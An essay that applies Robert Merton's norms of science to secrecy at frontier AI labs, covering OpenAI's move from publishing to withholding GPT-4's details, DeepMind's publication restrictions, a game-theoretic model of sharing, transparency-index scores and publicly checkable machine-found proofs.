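# Commercial secrecy at frontier AI labs and the open-weights debate, judged by Merton's norms of science

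## What Merton's norms ask of scientists

Artificial intelligence (AI) developed as an academic field whose researchers published their methods, but the companies that now lead it keep their most important methods secret. Whether that is a loss to science or ordinary business depends on what science requires of scientists. Discussion of that question usually starts from a 1942 essay by the American sociologist Robert Merton.

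A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's app or paid interface. Some closed models are released with very little information about how they were made, as GPT-4 was in 2023. An open-weights model, such as Meta's Llama models, is one whose weights anyone can download, though the developer may not release the training data and code. An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and the information about training data that someone would need to study and rebuild it.

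Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, wrote while political movements were attacking science and Nazi ideologues were setting "Aryan" research against the rest. He took the goal of science to be the extension of certified knowledge, and asked which rules of conduct serve that goal. No code listed them. Merton inferred them from scientists' habits, from their writings on the scientific spirit and from what made them indignant, and he arrived at four:

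- Universalism: judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality, race or class of the person making it.
- Communism: treat findings as common property and communicate them.
- Disinterestedness: do not let self-interest bend claims.
- Organized skepticism: suspend judgment, and examine beliefs by evidence and logic even where other institutions hold them sacred.

Commercial secrecy bears most directly on communism and disinterestedness.

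### Communism

Merton used "communism" to mean common ownership of knowledge, not the political system, and later writers often prefer "communalism". Every finding rests on earlier ones, so he treats it as a product of collaboration that belongs to the community, and he leaves the discoverer with almost no rights over it. Boyle's law is named after Boyle, but neither he nor his heirs could decide who used it. The discoverer gets recognition, which Merton calls the scientist's "sole property right".

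This explains why scientists fight so bitterly over who was first, even though they supposedly don't own their findings. Credit is their only reward, and by custom it goes to whoever publishes first (the priority rule). On this view, Newton and Leibniz's quarrel over the calculus was about credit. Such rivalry does not threaten common ownership, because scientists have to share a finding to get credit for it. Self-interest therefore gives them a reason to fulfill their duty to share, at least as long as they want recognition.

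Merton calls secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". His example is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Cavendish gained nothing by withholding them and may have been modest, but Merton thinks the modesty "seriously misplaced" and quotes the novelist Aldous Huxley's feeling that such a man is "selfish and anti-social". Withholding findings violates the norm whatever the reason, so read literally, the norm applies equally to a lab that withholds a method for fear of misuse and one that does so for profit. Merton wrote the essay before Hiroshima, and it makes no exception for findings that are dangerous to share.

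Merton writes that the communism of science is incompatible with treating technology as private property. He cites an 1897 US court decision, in a case against the American Bell Telephone Company, that allowed an inventor to withhold knowledge of an invention from the public. Some scientists had responded to this conflict by patenting their work to make sure the public could use it, others wanted scientists to found companies, and still others wanted socialism. Merton reports these positions without choosing among them. Trade secrets are further from the norm than the patents he had in mind, because only a patent requires its holder to publish the invention.

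### Disinterestedness

Merton's norm does not require scientists to be selfless. People had credited scientists with a passion for knowledge, idle curiosity and concern for humanity, but he thought the search for a special motive was misdirected. In his view, "a distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives" sets science apart. Whether vain or saintly, scientists do well to report honestly if their colleagues are likely to catch them when they don't.

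Merton's evidence was that fraud seemed to him virtually absent from science. He saw no sign that scientists were more honest than other people, so he attributed this to their working conditions, in which results are verifiable and fellow experts verify them. Competition for priority gives scientists reasons to cheat, but this checking leaves them little opportunity. This view now looks too optimistic. The philosophers of science Bright and Heesen (2023), in *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, grant that pressure to publish tempts academics too into questionable practices such as p-hacking, trying analyses until one passes the threshold for statistical significance. That counts against Merton's estimate of how well the policing works, but leaves his account of who does it and how mostly intact.

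Merton's account ties disinterestedness to communism. The demand for disinterestedness, he writes, "has a firm basis in the public and testable character of science". Rivals can test only findings that are shared, as communism requires, and their testing keeps self-interest from distorting claims. Secrecy therefore weakens both norms. When a company announces a result but withholds the method, outsiders have to rely on its researchers' honesty, which Merton thought science had managed to avoid. This is so even though the company has not told a falsehood and its researchers may be as honest as any in a university.

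He also describes how the control can fail. Physicians and lawyers serve clients who cannot judge their work, whereas scientists mostly answer to one another. When scientists' main audience becomes lay people, their incentives to evade the norms grow, and once qualified peers can no longer hold them to account, they can abuse their authority as experts. Merton was thinking of totalitarian spokesmen on race and history, a very different case from AI companies, but a company that addresses claims about its models to customers, investors and legislators is also speaking largely to people who cannot check them.

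### How far scientists hold and follow the norms

Merton had no survey data, but later surveys support his account of scientists' ideals. In a 2010 study, Anderson and colleagues asked scientists how researchers ought to behave. By Bright and Heesen's account, more than 75% supported each of the four norms, and no more than about 25% supported the counternorms, the opposite rules that scientists also follow in practice. Support for sharing was even higher among geneticists. In the survey behind American Scientist's *Sharing in Science*, 49% agreed completely and 42% agreed somewhat that scientists should share results freely with all their peers.

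*Normative dissonance in science* (2007) draws on answers from 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. On average, they saw other scientists' behaviour as closer to the counternorms than to the norms, especially in more competitive fields. These are impressions, and people may judge their colleagues harshly, so the study is better evidence of disillusion than of how often scientists hide results.

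Disinterestedness seems to have the least support. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* summarises a survey of British academics in which it was the least popular norm and 42% linked their research to funding opportunities. But the wording of the norm matters. The version Mallick gives students in *Counter Norms* says that scientists "are motivated by the desire for knowledge and discovery" and not by personal gain. This treats the norm as a claim about motives, a reading Merton rejected. An academic who reports pursuing grants has not admitted to distorting results.

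The counternorms come from Mitroff's *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974). For three and a half years during the Apollo missions, Mitroff studied 42 of the most prestigious scientists working on the lunar rocks. Alongside Merton's impersonal norms, he found rules rooted in the personal character of science. The Embassy of Good Science's *Mertonian norms* lists the counternorms as secrecy, particularism (judging work by who did it), interestedness and dogmatism. Mitroff argued that science needs the tension between the two sets, so he did not regard the counternorms as mere lapses. Davis (2007) quotes him as writing of the norms that "if any were unrestrained, science would probably collapse".

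If Mitroff is right, some secrecy is normal in science, and the fact that a lab keeps secrets proves little. But academic scientists mostly keep a new result secret so that they can be the first to publish it, and the secrecy ends with publication. When a company earns its money from a method, its secrecy has no such end point. Mitroff's study of moon scientists is therefore weak support for keeping a method secret indefinitely.

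### Whether the norms bind a company

A company may fairly reply that these norms don't apply to it. Scientists accept them as members of a profession that rewards them with recognition. A company answers to its owners, depends on revenue, and never agreed to treat its findings as common property. Merton's purposes lend this reply some support, since he wasn't setting out duties for private firms. According to *Merton Redux*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he hoped the norms would insulate science from state control.

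The AI companies did, however, adopt many scientific practices. Houssard's *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes corporate laboratories that emulate academia, attend scientific conferences and circulate their findings as papers. It also cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhD graduates now go straight into industry. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk's Latest Dust-Up* (2024), companies such as Meta and Google for years hired leading university researchers and let them keep publishing. So the firms used the norms when it suited them. That makes the reply harder to defend, but it hardly obliges a company to publish forever.

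Bright and Heesen offer an answer that does not depend on anyone's consent, because it concerns what counts as scientific rather than what a company has promised. They argue that the social norm of communism holds the scientific community together and separates science from other inquiry. On their view, a claim is scientific if its makers put it before the scientific community and assert no property rights that hinder others from accessing, using or evaluating it. The more a claim lives up to this norm, the more scientific it is. Alchemists with secret journals fall short, as do cranks who share eagerly but ignore all criticism, and so does much commercial research. Bright and Heesen reject defining science as success at finding things out, because that would exclude failed theories and studies that find nothing, which are plainly part of science, and include ordinary eyesight, which is highly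 reliable.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in May 2024. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had just raised $6 billion, had asked him on X what "science" he had done in the past five years. LeCun pointed to more than 80 technical papers and, as The Wall Street Journal reports, added, "If you do research and don't publish, it's not Science." In the same exchange, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk and Yann LeCun's social media feud highlights key differences* also covers, he argued that technological progress "would slow to a crawl" if researchers didn't share their work. LeCun had an interest in the answer, since Meta and xAI were competing for researchers, but by Merton's norms that is no reason to dismiss an argument anyone can examine.

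LeCun's position differs slightly from Bright and Heesen's. In the passage that Houssard quotes, LeCun requires research to be "correct and reproducible". Bright and Heesen would reject the requirement that it be correct, since mistaken work can be good science. Under criticism, LeCun retreated to the claim that research not published "in some way" will probably have no impact. That is a prediction about influence, and a company whose product reaches millions of people could reasonably dispute it.

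Secret wartime research is a harder case for both. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb with almost no open publication, and most people would call what its physicists did science. A physicist's blog post, 4gravitons' *Does Science Require Publication* (2024), argues that it was not, because Soviet scientists had to rediscover most of the work. The post then partly withdraws this claim. The project's scientists wrote reports for one another, so perhaps they did science within a small community, only more slowly than an open one would have. A frontier lab whose staff review each other's internal papers could claim the same, but it could not claim review by rivals. Merton's policing depends on people who would be glad to find a mistake, and colleagues who share an employer also share its interest in the result.

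Bright and Heesen say that their main motivation is to highlight problems with commercial research, and that they prefer communism to the other norms chiefly because it suits this purpose. So commercial research's failure to meet their criterion adds nothing to the case against it. The alchemists, the cranks and the null results give the criterion modest independent support. Bright and Heesen allow that other norms might serve as well, and disclaim "anything like a knockdown argument". Their evidence of harm comes largely from industries such as drugs and tobacco, where companies buried or slanted findings, and AI labs may not behave the same way. They also respond only briefly to the worry that companies forced to share would do less research, saying that the state could always nationalise them.

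A frontier lab can therefore reject the definition without contradicting itself. It would have more trouble rejecting Merton's older argument about disinterestedness, which is that testing by rivals normally keeps self-interest out of claims. If rivals cannot test a lab's claims, that check is missing whether or not the lab calls its work science.

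## Why OpenAI stopped publishing how its models are made

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab and promised much of what Merton's norm of communism requires. In its founding announcement, OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, share any patents with the world, and collaborate freely with other institutions. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reports that co-founder Elon Musk said he chose the name because he wanted the lab to be transparent and publish all its research. Less than eight years after its founding, OpenAI was selling access to a model and would not disclose the model's size.

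### From the founding promise to GPT-4

The founders privately had doubts about openness almost from the start. On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, who led the rival lab DeepMind, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the danger to the world, and linked to a blog post called *Should AI Be Open?*. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, summarised the post for Musk in an email that later became evidence in court and is reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). The danger described in the post was a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from modest ability to far beyond human level. If safe AI is also harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps anyone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

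Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

Sutskever added in a parenthesis that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange in a post responding to a lawsuit from Musk, but replaced the parenthesis with an ellipsis in the main text. Merton's norm allows for such a motive, but a lab that shares to attract recruits has less reason to share once it can attract them in other ways.

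By OpenAI's account, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk in all, and more than $90 million from other donors. In late 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit entity, but could not agree on how much of it Musk would control, and he left in February 2018.

OpenAI then restricted publication in steps. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive writing. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. OpenAI had described the method from the beginning, so it delayed only the release of the weights.

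OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2. *Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023), a review of the technology, describes how outsiders had to apply for access through an online interface. The GPT-3 paper still gave the sizes of eight versions, the largest with 175 billion weights, and listed the collections of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles in the training data. Other researchers therefore knew roughly what they would have to build, even though they couldn't run the model themselves.

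With GPT-4, in March 2023, they no longer did. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is long and full of exam results, but its account of how the company made the model takes up a few sentences. GPT-4 was a transformer, the standard design for language models. It learned to predict the next piece of text from public and licensed data, and OpenAI then adjusted it using human feedback. The company withheld:

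- the architecture, including the model's size
- the hardware
- the amount of computing power used in training
- how it constructed the dataset
- the training method

Even OpenAI's graph of how well it predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller models sets the computing power used to train GPT-4 at 1, so readers cannot work out the real amount.

OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also acknowledged "the scientific value of further transparency" and promised further details to third parties who could help it weigh that value against these reasons.

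Outsiders had to guess what OpenAI left out. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticizes OpenAI's report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the architecture. It combines OpenAI's graph with published scaling laws to estimate that the model has about 17 trillion weights, nearly a hundred times as many as GPT-3. The estimate depends on several assumptions, and only OpenAI could have confirmed or corrected it.

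### Which reason came first

Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told Kahn that OpenAI was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want rivals to copy its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, when models could easily do great harm. This is good evidence about OpenAI's motives, because the commercial reason is less flattering and he had little to gain by exaggerating it.

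Critics mocked OpenAI's name. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI tweeted that "we can call it shut on 'Open' AI", and complained that a 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set.

The safety reason should still be taken seriously, because Sutskever had given a version of it in 2016, when OpenAI had no product to protect. A lab that expects to need secrecy later might also start early, since it cannot take back what it has published. But Sutskever's argument was about how to build AI far more powerful than GPT-4. It is harder to see how it applies to a list of training data or the type of hardware, and OpenAI did not explain which of the omitted details would have been dangerous to publish.

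Musk, who had agreed to less openness in 2016 with a "Yup," later sued OpenAI and its leaders for abandoning the nonprofit mission. OpenAI cited that reply as proof that he never thought the mission required open-sourcing the most advanced AI. After a three-week trial, a federal jury in Oakland rejected his claims on May 18, 2026. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was advisory, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the case.

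The jury ruled against Musk because he had missed the three-year limit for filing. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI's change of course was justified. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW (2026).

### Whether rivals followed

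Google DeepMind seems to have moved in the same direction. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had made it harder to publish research (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

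Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017. OpenAI built its GPT models on it (the T stands for "transformer"), and ChatGPT then became a threat to Google. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research To Give Google an Edge* (2025) quotes a scientist as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

A six-month wait is not so different from the temporary secrecy of academic scientists. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also reports a more troubling claim by researchers, that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If they are right, DeepMind was choosing what to publish partly by whom it would embarrass, which bears on disinterestedness as well as communism. All of this comes from one newspaper's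 unnamed sources, so it is better evidence that DeepMind tightened its publication rules than of how often it suppresses a result.

Researchers who score other developers on transparency have found considerable differences in how much they disclose. OpenAI released open-weights models again in 2025.

### Why publishing pays scientists

Merton thought that scientists share because sharing earns them recognition. It is less clear why they would share unfinished work, because a scientist who publishes a first step gets some credit but also helps rivals take the next step before she does.

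*Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen 2017) models this trade-off as a game. Two or more researchers race through a project with several stages. Whoever finishes a stage either publishes it or keeps it secret. Publishing earns her credit for that stage and any earlier ones still unpublished, but lets everyone else start on the next. Secrecy gives her a head start, but a rival may publish the same stage first and take the credit. Finishing times are random, and a researcher's chance of finishing next is her speed divided by the sum of everyone's speeds.

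Whether researchers share their work depends on how credit is spread across its stages. Suppose a stage carries credit c, and a researcher works at speed λ, so that the stage takes her 1/λ on average. Heesen considers the case where, for every researcher, c × λ is never larger for a later stage than for an earlier one, which means that credit is proportional to difficulty or favours the early stages. He proves that publishing every stage immediately is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. This result doesn't require researchers to be generous or to fear disapproval. Researchers who experiment now and then, and keep whatever earned more credit, will almost always end up sharing too.

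He also gives an example in which sharing fails. Two equally good researchers compete on two stages worth 16 points each, but the second takes only a third as long, so its reward is too high for its difficulty. If both share, each can expect 16 points. If only one shares, she can expect 15 and her rival 17. Both therefore keep their results secret, and each can again expect 16. Neither gains from the secrecy, and others have to wait longer for the result.

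The philosopher Michael Strevens, whose account Heesen disputes, thinks that rivals normally have a reason to hide unfinished work. He explains sharing as the result of a social contract. Sharing makes it more likely that someone will complete the project, so a contract that doesn't change the rivals' chances relative to one another makes each of them better off. But each would do even better by breaking the contract while the others kept it, so it has to be enforced. Heesen concedes that Strevens's model is arguably more realistic in one respect, since it allows for projects that nobody completes.

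The two accounts suggest different remedies for AI labs. If Heesen is right, labs can stop sharing without anyone breaking a promise, because the rewards have moved to the last stage, and moving them back would restore sharing. If Strevens is right, rivals have to agree to share and keep that agreement.

### Why publishing pays a company less

A simplified case, invented for illustration, shows how much the rewards matter. Two equally fast labs race through two stages worth c1 and c2. One lab finishes stage 1 and makes a one-time choice whether to publish. Its rival publishes whatever it finishes.

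If the first lab publishes, it collects c1 and has an even chance of winning stage 2, so it can expect c1 + c2/2. If it withholds, it has an even chance of finishing stage 2 before the rival finishes stage 1, in which case it collects both c1 and c2. Otherwise the rival publishes stage 1 and takes c1, and the two labs race for stage 2 on equal terms. Withholding is therefore worth (c1 + c2)/2 + c2/4, or c1/2 + 3c2/4.

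| Rewards for stages 1 and 2 | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 and 10 | 6 | 8 |

Publishing and withholding are equally good when the second stage is worth twice as much as the first. When it is worth more than that, withholding is better. One lab's secrecy also gives its rival more reason to be secretive. If the two stages are worth 1 and 10 and the rival withholds, withholding is worth 8.25 and publishing is worth 6.

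The AI market looks more like the second row. Customers pay for a working model, not for the paper that made it possible. A company that publishes an early step gets some prestige, but its competitors can then use that step too. Physicists have faced the same risk. Heesen mentions that Schawlow and Townes published the theory of the laser and then lost the race to build one, at least partly because their paper spurred on other teams. They still got credit for the theory, but that credit is worth more to a physicist than to a company's shareholders. Google was in a similar position after publishing the transformer.

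The final stage is even more valuable because being first with a product can help a company build the next one. Ryan Lowe of OpenAI told Kahn that feedback from ChatGPT's users had helped refine GPT-4, an advantage that rivals with fewer users would struggle to match.

In one respect, the game understates a company's incentive to keep secrets. Heesen's researchers always publish the last stage because they get no credit otherwise, but a company can sell its finished model without ever publishing how it works. However, several labs sell competing models at once, so a lab can earn money without finishing first, which somewhat weakens the case for secrecy. The illustration shows the direction of the incentives, but its numbers are not estimates.

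Companies have some reasons to publish, and Sutskever named recruitment as one. Researchers want their names on papers because a scientific reputation stays with them when they change jobs, and some believe in sharing for its own sake. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes, from the Financial Times, a former DeepMind researcher who complained that the company now "cares more about product and less about getting research results out". These pressures probably explain why the labs still publish as much as they do. But they did not prevent the secrecy around GPT-4, and a rich company can instead offer researchers other rewards, such as shares and more computing power than any university has.

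### Sharing only safety findings

Some contributors to online AI safety forums have suggested a narrower bargain, in which rivals keep their commercial methods secret but share what they learn about making models safe. This is more promising than asking them to share everything, because a safety finding may win a lab few customers, while an accident at one lab could bring distrust and regulation on all of them. Their interests are therefore less opposed than in Heesen's game, and their situation is closer to the one in which Strevens thinks a contract would work.

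Safety and commercial value overlap, which makes safety work harder to share. Lowe said that OpenAI spent about six months adjusting GPT-4 to be safer and easier to use. One of the methods it used, training on human feedback, also helped make ChatGPT so engaging. A lab that shared such work as a safety finding would give away part of its product. Safety findings can also embarrass a lab, and the reports about DeepMind suggest that this may be enough for a lab to withhold a paper.

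Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, dated December 3, 2026, shows that some sharing is possible. Four of its seven authors are from Apollo, a safety research organisation, and there is one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, another safety group. The paper offers a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, make a trait more common. Developers could use it to find out what encourages bad traits and deal with the cause, and such knowledge could be useful to every lab.

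So employees of direct competitors can publish safety research together, but this is much less than an agreement between their employers. Each company contributed one author, and a note on the paper attributes the research agenda and broader judgments to the Apollo authors alone. A general method of measurement is also relatively easy to share, because a lab can publish it without revealing how it trains its models. It would be harder to share a finding that helped rivals build a better product, or one that showed a lab's current model to be unsafe.

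### When safety is the main reason

Two days later, OpenAI and Anthropic gave a much clearer example of secrecy for the sake of safety. They announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact timelines of discovery. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer "post-quantum" standards.

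A few months earlier, by contrast, Anthropic had described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* attacks on HAWK, a newer scheme for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone who has the code for an attack like the one on HAWK can check whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to verify, and may need both a computer-checked proof and an expert to confirm that the proof addresses the right question.

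The same company therefore published attacks that endangered nobody but withheld attacks on cryptography in use. Commercial rivalry does not explain that difference well, because neither company sells attacks on encryption and the two rivals announced the problem together. They also told people what to do about it, and are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. They may still have gained from the announcement, which advertises how capable their unreleased models are, but they could have gained more publicity by publishing the attacks.

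With GPT-4, OpenAI withheld nearly everything a competitor might want without tying the omissions to any particular danger, and its secrecy had no natural end. By contrast, the danger from the cryptographic findings should shrink as the world moves to the new standards, and so should the reason for hiding the methods. The companies have not said when they will publish the methods. If they still refuse once the old cryptography is out of use, the safety explanation will be much harder to believe.

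## What secrecy does to the credibility of company claims

If a lab announces that its new model answers 90% of the questions on a medical exam correctly, an outsider who wants to test the claim needs the questions, the exact instructions the lab gave the model, and access to the same version of it. She also needs to know whether the questions were in the training data, because a high score means little if the model had already seen the answers. If the lab keeps these things secret, rivals can hardly do the checking that disinterestedness depends on in Merton's account. Even at an honest lab, staff with an interest in the score choose which instructions to use and which of several test runs to report.

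The lab also chooses which results anyone sees. Secrecy can therefore hide several different problems:

- Biased claims: the lab says something false or exaggerated.
- Selective publication: everything the lab publishes is true, but it holds back unfavourable results, as some scientists told the Financial Times that DeepMind did.
- A skewed choice of topics: the lab never studies questions whose answers might hurt it, so it has nothing to hold back.

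Outside testing can expose a biased claim, but it is much less effective at uncovering results unknown outside the lab or making up for studies that nobody did.

### What outsiders are missing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly attempt to measure what AI companies disclose. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the company's flagship model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its testing; and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers scored every answer independently, and the companies could contest the results. The scores measure how much a company discloses, not whether its disclosures are true.

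IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for resources. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders cannot rule out that any of the models trained on the questions used to test it. No company released what outsiders would need to reproduce its safeguard tests.

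The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The fall is partly due to changes in the index, because the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged and made several stricter. But there is more direct evidence that transparency declined. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

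Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that transparency depends mostly on how much each company cares about it. This may underrate the incentives for secrecy. IBM, which put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, sells mainly to other businesses and probably has less of a technical lead to protect than OpenAI or Google. The researchers also note that companies are most opaque about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

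### Claims about general intelligence

People can make biased claims in good faith. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, start from Merton's norms and argue that AI research makes it easy to believe more than the evidence supports. Companies have a lot of money at stake, academics need striking results, and people readily see human qualities in machines. They are concerned about claims that a model shows signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can handle many kinds of task as people do.

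Their main example is a 2023 paper by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, which went viral for its claim that language models had learned literal maps of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict something from a model's internal activity. In this case, the probes were fitted to predict a place's coordinates from the activity that its name produces.

Altmeyer and colleagues tried the same technique in cases where nobody would suspect understanding. They fed noisy coordinates of countries, mixed with many random numbers, into a small, untrained neural network, and a probe still recovered a rough map. They then probed a language model that other researchers had adapted to classify statements by the US Federal Reserve. The probe predicted higher inflation from sentences about rising prices and, to a lesser degree, from made-up sentences about rising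 numbers of birds.

These experiments show that a successful probe is weak evidence of understanding. They do not show that Gurnee and Tegmark's models lacked a map, because the untrained network was given the coordinates directly, whereas a language model has to learn geography from text. They also don't measure how capable today's models are. Altmeyer and colleagues ask for independent review, outside audits and "severe tests", which a claim would probably fail if it were false. These remedies are close to Merton's because they rely on other people to check the claims.

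Openness did not stop Gurnee and Tegmark, who were academics, from overstating their findings, but it made the overstatement easier to correct. One of the models they probed was Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released, so anyone with the skill could repeat the work. Critics responded immediately, and the revised paper is more careful. Outsiders could not have run the same probe on GPT-4, because they had no access to its internal activity.

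### What companies choose to study and publish

Houssard's study, cited earlier on corporate laboratories, also compares how often company and academic papers are formally published. Houssard selected about 9,250 papers in four fields from Papers with Code, a website that linked AI papers to their code, and classified them by their authors' employers. About 80% came from academic teams, 15% from mixed teams and 5% from companies alone. Of the academic papers, 23.2% were formally published, compared with 14.3% of the mixed papers and 4.7% of the company-only papers.

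These figures measure how often papers that were already online with their code went on to formal publication, not how much work was kept secret. Company researchers may formally publish less often because their careers depend on it less. Even the academic rate looks low for a field that publishes mainly at conferences, so the database may have missed some publications. Measuring selective publication would also require data on work that companies never released, which this sample excludes.

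Houssard's results on topics are more informative. After correcting for the larger number of academic papers, Houssard found that papers with an industry author covered a narrower range of topics and combined them in more conventional ways. Papers by mixed academic and industry teams resembled those by industry teams alone. Houssard suggests that industry partners steer the research, though companies may also join projects that already suit them.

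Strauss, Moure and colleagues (*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, 2025) asked whether companies neglect the harms their products cause in use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI by researchers at five leading AI companies and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper. They then searched titles and abstracts for keywords on high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. By this count, 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities' output) matched.

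Strauss and colleagues infer that commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk draw companies away from such harms. The overall figures only weakly support this. Universities, which have no chatbot to protect, also published little on these areas, perhaps because only the companies have records of how people use their models, a point Strauss and colleagues stress. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability as a whole, 16% against 12%.

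The breakdown by area fits the commercial explanation better. Relative to their total output, companies published about twice as much as universities on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors (24 of 1,527 papers against 28 of 3,578), and about a third as much on misinformation (8 against 53). Customers notice wrong answers, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. These numbers are small, however, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. The count also excludes system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models, which often include tests for some of these risks.

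### Proofs that anyone can check

Some claims require no trust, even when they come from a secret model. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Fourier transform, a calculation used in MRI scanners, audio compression and mobile phones. The standard method, in use since 1965, takes on the order of N log N operations for N samples, and mathematicians did not know whether a faster one was possible. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that in the standard theoretical model, the minimum number of operations is N times the square root of log N, give or take arbitrarily small powers of the logarithm.

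OpenAI released the proof in a form that Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, can verify step by step. An outsider has since rebuilt and rechecked it without needing the weights or training data, or having to trust OpenAI. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a secret method makes a claim less credible, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how OpenAI found it.

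Readers still have to check that the formal statement matches the announcement. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes such work on another OpenAI proof from the same day, about how many arithmetic operations it takes to multiply matrices. The group rebuilt the proof and ran it through two separate checking programs. It also found that OpenAI had formalized one of the results only for a special kind of network, and it supplied a formal link to ordinary circuits.

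Not all of OpenAI's mathematics is in this form. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of papers that an unreleased OpenAI model produced, repeats the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, was less careful in October 2025, when he announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Live in the Future (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. LeCun and Hassabis, who both worked for competitors, joined in the criticism, and Weil deleted the post. The policing Merton described worked quickly here because anyone could look up the published solutions.

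Correct proofs do not rule out selective publication. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists ten successes, but a reader cannot tell from ten correct proofs how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve. That number matters to anyone judging how good the model is, though not to a mathematician who only wants the theorems.

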